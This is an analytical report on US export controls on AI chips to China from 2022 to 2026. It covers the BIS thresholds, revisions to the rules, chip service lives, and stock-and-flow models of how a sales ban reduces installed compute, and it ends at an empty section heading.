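# Are US export controls on AI chips working? The delay between a sales ban and its effect on Chinese AI

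## What the controls restrict, and how they changed from 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that regulates exports with possible military uses, writes and enforces the rules. The rules require sellers to apply for a license and seldom forbid a sale outright, but for the strongest chips BIS has mostly reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which amounts to a ban. The rules also cover chips made outside the United States, because BIS claims jurisdiction over many foreign products made with American technology, software or tools. This matters because Nvidia, the American market leader, gets its chips from factories in Taiwan.

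After four years, people still disagree about whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI, partly because a sales ban takes time to have an effect. Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already own for years, and they need more time to turn chips into AI models and models into widely used services. The controls have also changed so often that "the chip ban" refers to different rules in 2022 than in 2024 or 2026.

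### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia makes the best-known ones, the A100 and H100. Its American competitor AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also make AI chips. "Compute" means the computing power someone has available for AI, measured by the capacity of the chips.

Training is the computation that produces a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. The chips run text or images through the model, measure how far off its predictions are, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and they must keep exchanging intermediate results. Chips sit idle while they wait for data from one another, so training needs fast connections between chips as well as fast arithmetic.

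Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for its users. Producing one answer takes far less computation than training, and a handful of chips can do it. But the chips have to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as they generate the answer, so memory speed often limits how fast they can work. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory mounted right beside the processor. Newer training methods have a model generate large amounts of text and learn from the results, so a chip that is good at inference now helps with training too.

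### How the rules define a controlled chip

BIS sets performance limits for chips, and sellers check the manufacturer's specifications against them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) required a license to export a data-center chip to China only if the chip both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

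Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion such operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the controls only just covered it. The H100 exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin, with a score of about 15,800 and connections at 900 gigabytes per second.

The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. Nvidia therefore cut the connection speed of its banned chips to 400 gigabytes per second, kept their raw processing power the same, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and the H800. Large training runs lost some efficiency on these chips. BIS acknowledged a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

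So BIS dropped the test of connection speed. It kept the processing score under a new name, total processing performance (TPP), and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a few restricted ones. A data-center chip then needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Sellers could ship some chips below these limits to China after notifying BIS, which gave itself 25 days to review each notice. This rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

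Nvidia responded with the H20, which it designed to comply with the curbs, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) noted. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 are just below the lower band, so Nvidia needed neither a license nor a notice. Yet the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, at 4.0 against 3.35 terabytes per second, and its connections are just as fast. The 2023 limits applied to arithmetic performance, where the H20 is weak, but it is strong in almost every other respect, which makes it a reasonable trade for inference.

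Later measures restored the missing properties. The 2025 restriction on the H20 was based on memory and connection speed, the 2026 licensing rule on TPP and memory speed, and the November 2026 remote-access rule on the combined TPP of whole data centers.

### The measures from 2022 to 2026

| Measure | Dates | What changed | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | On display October 7, 2022; published October 13; chip controls in force October 21 | License requirement for the A100, H100 and similar chips | A800 and H800; rented chips abroad |
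| Revised chip rule | Published October 25, 2023; in force November 17 | License requirement for the A800, H800 and dense smaller chips | H20; some weaker chips after notice to BIS; rented chips abroad |
| Memory rule | In force December 2, 2024; published December 5; compliance date for HBM December 31 | License requirement for HBM sold separately | H20, with its memory attached; rented chips abroad |
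| Diffusion framework | In force January 13, 2025; published January 15; main compliance date May 15; BIS renounced enforcement May 12–13 | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips and of the strongest models' weights | As before, since enforcement never began |
| H20 requirement | Nvidia informed April 9, 2025; policy reversed in July | License requirement for the H20 and equivalents | Weaker chips and rented chips abroad; from the summer, the H20 again under license |
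| H200 decision and rule | Announced December 8, 2025; rule published and in force January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review in place of a presumption of denial | H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, under license; rented chips abroad |
| Remote-access rule | Released November 15, 2026; on public inspection November 16; published and in force November 19 | License requirement for chips going to data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Rented chips below the limit or under license; H200 and weaker chips under license |

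The memory rule differs from the others because it concerned a component. HBM supplies the "memory capacity and bandwidth needed for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models", in the words of BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), and a Chinese company that designs its own AI chips has to get it from somewhere. The limit is a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the memory stack. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the control extends to stacks made outside the United States, where most of the supply originates. BIS left two openings: a license exception for some memory shipments, which BIS (2024) announced alongside the rule, and memory already packaged with a processor that was itself legal to sell.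 (BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking machines over the same years; they work more slowly and through a different route.)

The diffusion framework hardly counts as a control, although it appears in many timelines. The outgoing Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to govern the spread of AI chips and model weights worldwide. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the framework days before companies had to comply. The framework was still legally in effect when GAO wrote in May 2026, and BIS formally removed most of it only with the rule of November 2026. A data set that codes January 2025 as a tightening therefore includes a rule that BIS never applied.

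In April 2025 the government imposed the H20 license requirement by informing Nvidia directly, without publishing a rule. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a filing to investors that it now needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of them. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". The next day, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters) reported that the same restriction applied to AMD's MI308. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. The first ones followed in August, together with an arrangement to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. The licenses did not guarantee sales, because the Chinese authorities discouraged purchases.

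A larger reversal followed on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than six times that of the H20 and over three times the limit of 4,800. Five weeks later, BIS published a rule (Federal Register, 2026) that allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation exceeds both limits. The seller must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the shipment, and that the buyer will screen remote users. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount that American customers have received.

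Until November 2026 the controls covered physical chips but not remote access to their computing power. In guidance of May 31, 2026, which Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) summarize, BIS clarified that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license to receive controlled chips anywhere in the world, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needs one too. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap for remote access to a January 2009 BIS opinion that placed computing power supplied over a network outside the export rules. In October 2023 BIS cited reports of Chinese companies operating data centers abroad with restricted chips and asked cloud providers to comment on possible rules, but it did not issue a rule on remote access until three years later.

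The BIS interim final rule targets remote access to GPUs by controlling the sale of the hardware. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, roughly the processing power of 760 H100s, to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centers count as one and that a later change of use can also trigger the requirement. The rule also adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to China in breach of US rules.

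BIS (2026) announced the release of this last rule "today" in a press release dated Sunday, November 15. Wiley Rein gives November 16 as the date of issue, and Morrison Foerster says BIS filed the rule for public inspection that day. The rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on November 19. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit then had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, so as of early December 2026 the rule can hardly have changed anyone's supply of compute.

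### Why no single start date exists

The first chip controls took effect on October 21, 2022, not on October 7, the date usually used to compare Chinese AI before and after the controls. In her public briefing, Kendler (2022), then the BIS official in charge of export administration, said the rule was displayed on October 7 and published on October 13. Nvidia was restricted earlier. In late August, the government told it in a private letter that sales of the A100 and H100 to China required a license. In October 2023, the government again told Nvidia to comply at once, weeks before the new rule's published effective date.

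These differences amount to days or weeks, which matters little in a study of annual data. Legal substitutes make it harder to date the start of the restrictions. For another year after the first rule, Chinese companies could legally buy the H100's processing power in the form of the H800, so autumn 2023 is a better start date for training than autumn 2022. For inference, the H20 provided a good legal supply until April 2025, and that supply was cut off only briefly. For Chinese chip designers who depend on foreign memory, the relevant date is December 2024. For companies that rent computing power abroad, the restriction has only just begun. The controls have also loosened as well as tightened, since in January 2026 the government reopened a licensed route to the level of processing power it had cut off in 2022.

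Buyers also react to export rules before they take effect. When companies asked for longer notice of new rules in 2023, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese users time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile components for supercomputers. The same is true of finished chips. If companies rush to order before a ban, purchases rise first and fall afterward. Comparing the two periods then exaggerates the fall, while the extra chips are still in use.

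### What the controls are for

BIS justified the 2022 rule on military and security grounds. It named nuclear weapons design, missile development, military decision-making, intelligence and surveillance as the Chinese uses it meant to limit. Judged by those aims, the rule's success depends on what China's armed forces and security services can do with AI, and outsiders see little of that. China's total compute is a poor measure of those abilities, because a weapons laboratory may need only a small share of the country's chips and the government can give it priority over commercial users. The military could therefore be well supplied while the rest of the country runs short. BIS also complained that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it harder to tell the two uses apart.

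By October 2023 BIS had centered its reasoning on frontier models, the most capable of their time, because it saw them as having the greatest potential in advanced warfare. Success here means that training runs in China are smaller or later than they would otherwise have been, even if China eventually reaches the same level of ability. The natural evidence is the size of the largest runs and the date at which Chinese models reach a given level. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, similarly describes the 2024 package as aiming to delay advanced AI in China and impair its chip industry.

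Limiting large-scale use is a different goal, and officials have stated it less directly. The 2023 rule mentions the "development and deployment" of models together, and the limit of 12 million TPP in the remote-access rule applies to both training and inference. A country may train an excellent model and still lack the chips to run it for hundreds of millions of people or for large numbers of automated agents, so rankings of the best models are almost no help in judging whether the controls limit use. That requires data on the total stock of working chips, the amount of inference they perform, and the prices and waiting times that users face.

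The January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Because this aim is relative, Chinese AI can advance quickly without defeating it, provided that American AI advances at least as fast, and the right measure is a ratio or a time gap between the two countries. The 50 percent cap applies this idea narrowly, since it compares sales of the same product and ignores the newer chips that American companies buy. Licensed sales of the H200 can be consistent with staying ahead, but they are much harder to reconcile with the 2023 aim of keeping chips this powerful out of Chinese training runs altogether.

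## How long an AI chip stays in use

An AI chip's service life runs from its installation until its owner stops using it for AI. That happens when the chip breaks, when it costs more to run than it earns, or when the owner wants its electricity and space for something better. The often-quoted figure of three to four years is close to the time a generation of chips stays in use for training the most advanced models, but most chips can do other AI work for considerably longer. Writers on the subject also often treat the time an owner takes to write off the purchase price as the chip's life, but a chip can stay in use after that.

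How long chips last affects how soon export controls take effect. A Chinese company that installed A100s in early 2022 would have lost them by 2025 if chips last three years, but would have them until 2030 if they last eight.

### Physical failure

The shortest estimate in circulation is that AI chips wear out after one to three years of heavy use. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* popularized it on the Tom's Hardware website in October 2024. (Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs, or graphics processing units.) Shilov took the estimate from a social-media post by an investor, Tech Fund, who quoted an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Shilov admitted that Tom's Hardware could not verify the architect's identity, but thought the claim had merit because modern AI chips give off 700 watts of heat or more. TrendForce (2024) repeated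 the figure the same month, and BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* did so later, from the same anonymous quote.

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Sean Goedecke traced the claim further back, to what seems to be an interview from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke notes that these experts have a reason to sound sure, since confident ones get invited back. The architect also gave no failure rate, only an opinion beginning "I think", so the interview is very weak evidence for a claim about millions of chips.

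Shilov also cited data from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and traced 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. Those 220 events amount to 1.3 percent of the chips in 54 days, or about 9 percent in a year, which Shilov treated as the rate at which chips fail. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, objects that Meta counted interruptions, not replacements. One error can halt a whole training run, but most memory errors disappear once the chip has switched to a spare row of memory and the job has restarted. Even if 9 percent of the working chips did fail permanently every year, that would not support the three-year limit, because three quarters of the chips would still work after three years and 57 percent after six.

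Records of actual replacements give much lower rates. Zeoli cites Delta, an academic computing cluster where technicians replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36 and 0.82 percent a year. Two replacements are too few to estimate the H100 rate precisely, and it could be near 3 percent. Even at that rate, more than four fifths of the chips would remain after six years.

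Older machines have longer records, though mostly of scientific computing. On the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2018, chips began to fail in 2016 because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that these failures were strongly linked to heat and usage, so the anonymous architect was right that hard use shortens a chip's life, but the time scale was different. According to Goedecke's reading of the study's survival chart, over 95 percent of chips in the best-cooled part of the machine survived three years. After six years, survival in that part ranged from above 90 percent in the coolest positions to just over 60 percent in the warmest. Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge later ran 27,756 of Nvidia's V100 chips at more than 80 percent utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4 percent of them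 ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct, though this figure excludes other kinds of fault.

Nobody has yet seen how the newest chips age. An eight-chip V100 server draws up to 3.5 kilowatts, while one with Nvidia's B300, the flagship of its Blackwell generation, draws 15.1, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. So the B300 may be less durable. The Delta figures are a better guide to the chips China bought before the bans, mainly A100s, H100s and their modified versions.

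### Frontier training

Recent generations of AI chips have been used in frontier training for roughly four years on average, according to IFP, counting from the generation's release rather than from when a buyer installs the chips. The H100 came out in 2022, so IFP expected Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20, to stay relevant for frontier training throughout 2026. By that estimate, an H800 bought in late 2023 would be useful for frontier training for about three years.

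IFP's evidence from December 2025 fits this estimate. Hopper chips were the main type in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, and most of the recently published frontier models had been trained on them. Owners also use different generations together. In June 2025, Hoppers still supplied over 70 percent of the computing power of Colossus, the data center of Elon Musk's xAI, although newer Blackwells had already arrived. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) gives chips only one to two years of use in training, but that is a general scheme for reusing chips, and the H100 had already been used for training longer than that.

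The four-year average covers only a handful of chip generations, and IFP expects the period to shrink because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three. The average also reflects what American companies could buy. Old chips can still train models, but these companies stop using them for training because newer ones do the same work for less money. IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 percent more than an equally powerful one of B300s. A company that cannot get B300s can pay the extra and keep training on Hopper chips such as the H200 after American companies have stopped.

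### From training to inference

Once an owner has better chips for training, it can switch the old cluster to inference with little or no change to the hardware. The owner divides the cluster into small groups, often single servers of eight chips, and loads a copy of a finished model onto each. Each group handles user requests independently, so slow connections between groups hardly matter and a broken chip takes only its own group out of service.

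Old chips are better at generating text than their arithmetic speed suggests. The chip must keep rereading the model's weights and stored data about the preceding text (the "key-value cache"), so its memory speed often matters more than its arithmetic speed. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a 2025 guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that chips use only about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity while generating text, against 30 to 50 percent in training. The rest of the time they are mostly waiting for memory. Chips' arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years and their memory speed only 1.6-fold. At those rates, a new chip would have nine times the arithmetic speed of a four-year-old one but only 2.6 times the memory speed. Somala estimates that chips one generation old may deliver 60 to 70 percent of the inference performance of current ones.

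IFP's specifications show the same pattern over a longer interval. An eight-chip A100 server reads 16 terabytes per second from memory and draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, while a B300 server reads 64 terabytes per second and draws up to 15.1 kilowatts. The A100 is two generations older, but it achieves 58 percent of the B300's memory speed per kilowatt and 94 percent per dollar of rent, at the median prices IFP collected.

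Software changes can move these ratios either way. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek designed a method that shrinks the key-value cache by more than 90 percent, so an old chip can serve more users at once. But because chips then spend less time waiting for memory, arithmetic speed again becomes the limit for short and medium-length texts, which increases the newer chips' lead. Somala expects old chips to hold up best on very long texts, which matter for AI agents and for models that reason at length before they answer.

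In SiliconANGLE's scheme, a chip serves users in real time during its third and fourth years, then runs batch jobs, which don't need immediate results, during its fifth and sixth. These jobs include generating training text, so even a chip this old can contribute to new models.

### Rent and running costs

A working chip is worth keeping on as long as it brings in more than it costs to run. Zeoli puts that cost at about $0.40 an hour for the A100, with $0.05 going to electricity and nearly all the rest to data center space. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. In September 2026 the market rate was $1.02 to $1.58, so a six-year-old chip still rented for about three times its running cost. If rents kept falling at the same pace, about 18 percent a year, they would not reach $0.40 until around 2031 or 2032. This projection is crude, but buyers are committing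 money on similar expectations. In August 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029.

H100 rents have fallen since 2023, but not steadily. They were above $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts dropped to $1.70 by October 2025. Demand then exceeded supply, and contract prices rose to $2.35 by March 2026. On September 14 the spot price, for rental without a long commitment, was $2.75.

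In *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shortly after the low point, Mihir Kshirsagar argued that chips have short useful lives. In December 2025, H100s rented for $2.10 and A100s for $1.35. Kshirsagar argued that these rents barely covered operating costs and that each new generation of chips would push rents lower. However, the note gives no operating cost, and both rents are well above Zeoli's estimate of $0.40. H100 rents also rose during 2026, contrary to the forecast.

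Kshirsagar's point about electricity is stronger. When a data center has no spare power, each old chip uses electricity that a new one could put to better use, so the owner may retire it while it still makes money. How soon depends on how much more efficient the new chips are, and estimates vary widely. Kshirsagar cites an index on which Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times more efficient than H100s. Goedecke gives a much smaller advantage over the older A100, five times the work for twice the power. Goedecke attributes Titan's retirement to this kind of calculation, since the machine could have kept working but the laboratory got more from spending the money on its successor.

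The owner could sell the chip instead of scrapping it, which would keep it in use elsewhere. Resale prices would be good evidence of how long buyers expect old chips to last, but Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the market is thin and prices swing with shortages and gluts. A buyer also needs data center space with power and cooling, and Kshirsagar adds that the companies with such space are largely the ones with old chips to sell.

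The most direct evidence of how long chips stay in use comes from when cloud companies retire them. Zeoli reports that Google closed its last rentals of Nvidia's P100 on September 21, 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 in 2025 after eight years. Zeoli also reports that both companies dropped the older K80 after about seven years. None of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. These periods run from launch to final withdrawal, so a V100 installed two years after launch served for six years at most. Goedecke cites a February 2026 statement by the head of AWS that the company had never retired an A100 server. Google says it runs eight-year-old AI chips of its own design at full utilization. Both companies have an interest in making their equipment sound durable, but these are specific factual claims and better evidence than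 an anonymous guess.

### Depreciation periods

Companies spread the price of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation, rather than counting it all as a cost in the year they buy it. In Rajgopal's example, a $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported costs if the owner assumes a four-year life, and $5,000 a year if the owner assumes eight. The large cloud companies commonly assumed three or four years for their servers before moving to five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). The old accounting periods may be one reason three to four years still sounds right to many people.

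| Company | Assumed life of servers | Last reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five years for some, six for others | January 2025: some cut from six years to five |
| Google | Six years | By 2023: lengthened to six |
| Meta | Five and a half years for most | January 2025: lengthened |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | July 2022: upper limit raised from four years to six |
| CoreWeave | Six years | |
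| Lambda | Five years | |
| Nebius | Four years | |

The last three companies specialize in renting out AI chips, so their periods are better evidence of how long such chips stay in use than the averages of companies that also run ordinary servers. SiliconANGLE, which collected these three periods, expects the large cloud companies to settle on five years. The Microsoft entry comes from Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, which quotes the company's filings. In July 2026 Microsoft also announced an extension from 15 to 25 years for its buildings (Fortune, 2026).

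Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its equipment would stay in use, and Meta lengthened its own in the same month. In the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon attributed the cut to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation for the year at $1.4 billion. Cooper adds that Amazon took a further charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta's extension lowered its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to filings quoted by Hudson Labs. The investor Michael Burry has accused the industry of inflating its profits through such extensions and estimates that it will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper disagrees, because accounting rules require each company to estimate how long it will use its own equipment, and companies with different replacement plans can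 honestly reach different estimates.

Neither side in this dispute is measuring how long chips work. Rajgopal warns investors that an old chip still in use does not prove the accounting right. Nor does a four-year depreciation period mean that the chip stops working after four years. A chip also loses value much faster than it loses computing power. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in 2023 would earn half of its six-year net income in the first two years. Its owner may have good reason to write it off quickly, but a working chip performs as many operations in its sixth year as in its first.

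### Do these figures apply to China?

Most of this evidence comes from American companies and laboratories that can buy a newer chip when they want one. Chips should stay in use longer in China, where they are scarcer. IFP estimated that China's production of AI chips would reach only 1 to 2 percent of American production in 2026, and that Huawei would not match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. An American operator short of electricity can replace A100s with B300s and get more work from the same supply, but a Chinese operator who switches off an A100 may have only another old or weaker chip to replace it.

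Different electricity prices are unlikely to reverse this. Zeoli estimates that power accounts for $0.05 of the A100's $0.40 hourly cost. If power cost four times as much, the total would be about $0.56, still far below the lowest American rent of $1.02. A shortage of chips would also tend to push Chinese rents higher.

Repairs could be a bigger difficulty. A replacement A100 from abroad requires the same US license as a new one. Nvidia also ended support for the V100's generation in its main programming software in August 2025, and will presumably do the same for the A100 one day. Chinese owners can take parts from broken machines and keep using older software, though this is less convenient. At the replacement rates recorded on Delta, they would not need many parts.

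Some of China's chips may also have been used lightly. Somala reports that many Chinese firms rushed to stockpile chips in 2023 to build their own large models, then gave up and left much of the equipment underused. Somala quotes an Alibaba Cloud researcher who said that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were really disconnected groups in different places. Such scattered chips are poorly suited to frontier training but can run inference. If wear depends on usage, as it did on Titan, the underused chips have more years left than their age suggests.

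Somala concludes that China's stock of A100s, A800s and H800s will stay useful for inference far longer than for training. This conclusion is based on how the hardware works, not on a count of chips in operation. American rental prices and retirement dates don't show how many of these chips were still running in China in 2026. Estimating that number would require Chinese evidence, such as cloud companies' rental listings or disclosures about their equipment.

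A service life of six to eight years is more plausible than three to four for estimating China's stock of AI chips. An A100 installed in early 2022 would then run until sometime between 2028 and 2030, and an H800 installed in 2023 until 2029 to 2031. American policy can change these dates. If Chinese owners received large licensed deliveries of H200s, they would have a reason to retire their A100s sooner, especially where space or power is short. A new ban would give them a reason to keep every working chip.

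## How a sales ban works through the stock of chips

A sales ban leaves every chip already in China where it is. It reduces the inflow, meaning the chips added in a given period from any source. The installed stock, all the AI chips in working use at a given time, shrinks only when old chips retire and nobody replaces them. If every chip has a service life of L years, the stock in any year is the sum of the last L years' inflows:

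stock in year t = inflow in year t + inflow in year t − 1 + … + inflow in year t − L + 1

With L = 4, the stock at the end of 2026 consists of the chips installed from 2023 to 2026. Those installed in 2022 have just dropped out. The sum has to be in computing power rather than number of chips, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones.

The effect of a ban depends heavily on how fast inflows were growing before it. The main public source on this is *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips the largest designers have delivered each quarter. Epoch AI expresses the totals in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so a B300 counts as about 2.5 and an H20 as 0.15. For most of the estimates, the upper end of the 90 percent interval is about twice the lower end.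 Epoch AI calculated from a trend line through the quarterly sales that the world's AI computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for China. Suppose a country's inflow of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, its chips last exactly four years, and a total ban begins just after a year in which the inflow was 1. The three inflows before that were 0.30, 0.09 and 0.03, so the stock is 1.42, and about 70 percent of it is a year old or less. An unrestricted rival starts with the same stock, and its inflow keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. The last two columns show a leaky ban, under which smuggling and other sources keep the inflow at 1 a year.

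| Years after the ban | Stock under a total ban | Rival's stock | Rival's stock as a multiple | Stock if the inflow stays at 1 | Rival's stock as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 15 | 12 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 51 | 51 | 4.0 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 169 | no stock left | 4.0 | 42 |

In the first year of a total ban, the country loses only 2 percent of its computing power, because the chips it retires date from a time when it was buying very few. After two years it has lost 8 percent. It falls behind its rival much sooner. The rival has 3.4 times as much computing power after one year and 12 times as much after two, almost entirely because it has kept buying chips.

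Under the leaky ban, the country's stock nearly triples in three years, yet the rival's stock ends up 13 times larger. So a growing Chinese stock does not show that a ban has failed. To judge the ban, we would need to know how fast the stock would have grown without it.

A constant ratio between the two countries' stocks can also mislead. Suppose the controls cut each year's inflow to half of what it would have been, and the halved inflow keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. The restricted country's stock still more than doubles in the first year. Its rival's stock is 1.5 times as large after one year and 1.8 times after two, and the ratio settles at 2 once all the pre-ban chips have retired. The two stocks then grow at the same rate, so someone who looked only at recent growth would conclude that the controls had no effect.

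Nvidia's legal chip sales to China were a nearly constant inflow of computing power in 2023 and 2024. By Epoch's quarterly estimates, Nvidia sold about 209,000 A800s and H800s in 2023 and about 963,000 H20s in 2024. That is 4.6 times as many chips, but their combined computing power was almost the same, at about 146,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 144,000 in 2024. Nvidia's sales of its other AI chips more than tripled over the same period. These figures exclude smuggled chips and China's own, so they don't cover the whole inflow.

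They also depend on the unit of measurement, since the H20's strength is its memory. Multiplying the same sales by each chip's memory speed (assuming the A800 and H800 match the A100 and H100) gives a nearly sevenfold increase from 2023 to 2024. So legal supply had stopped growing for training, but for the part of inference limited by memory speed, it was growing faster than the world's total computing power.

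### Other service lives and growth rates

The 3.3-fold growth rate is already somewhat out of date. In an October 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI, it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

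The table repeats the example of the total ban for three service lives and both growth rates.

| Service life | Yearly growth of inflows before the ban | Stock at the ban and after one, two and three years | Rival's stock as a multiple after one, two and three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.3-fold | 1.39; 1.30; 1.00; 0 | 3.5; 15; no stock left |
| 4 years | 3.3-fold | 1.42; 1.39; 1.30; 1.00 | 3.4; 12; 51 |
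| 6 years | 3.3-fold | 1.43; 1.43; 1.42; 1.39 | 3.3; 11; 37 |
| 3 years | 2.5-fold | 1.56; 1.40; 1.00; 0 | 2.8; 9.8; no stock left |
| 4 years | 2.5-fold | 1.62; 1.56; 1.40; 1.00 | 2.6; 7.3; 25 |
| 6 years | 2.5-fold | 1.66; 1.65; 1.62; 1.56 | 2.5; 6.4; 17 |

How long chips last determines when the stock runs out. If they last six years and inflows had grown 3.3-fold, the country still has 97 percent of its computing power three years into a total ban. But service life barely affects the rival's lead after one year, which is between 3.3 and 3.5 times in all three cases. The dispute over whether chips last three years or six therefore matters much more for predicting a fall in the country's own computing power than for predicting how far it falls behind its rival.

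The growth rate has more influence on the early gap. At 2.5-fold growth and a four-year chip life, the rival's stock is 7 times as large after two years, instead of 12 times. A ban does less relative damage when the rest of the world adds chips more slowly, so the slowdown since 2023 has weakened the controls somewhat, even where the rules stayed the same.

### When a count can ignore retirements

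Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals, but this makes little difference for the world as a whole. With 3.3-fold growth, the stock in the example would be 1.43 if chips never retired, less than 1 percent above the 1.42 for chips that last four years.

An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia chips up to the end of 2024, did include retirements. It assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. Changing the average to three or nine years moved the total only between 3 and 4 sextillion operations per second, and the growth rate stayed at 2.3-fold a year. In the same data, the share held by older chips fell quickly as newer ones arrived in much larger amounts. Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, went from 87 percent of the computing power of Nvidia chips still in use at the end of 2022 to 21 percent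 at the end of 2024, although its absolute computing power rose by about a tenth.

Leaving out retirements greatly overstates the stock of a country whose inflow has stopped growing. If the inflow in the example stays at 1 for six years after the ban, cumulative sales reach 7.4, but the true stock is 4.0 if chips last four years. Under a total ban, cumulative sales never fall, even as chips are retired. Estimating China's stock from sales totals therefore requires an assumption about service life, which matters more the longer the controls hold down purchases.

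### Retirement dates for chips bought before each ban

Adding the service life to the date of each ban gives a rough date for the retirement of the last chips bought before it.

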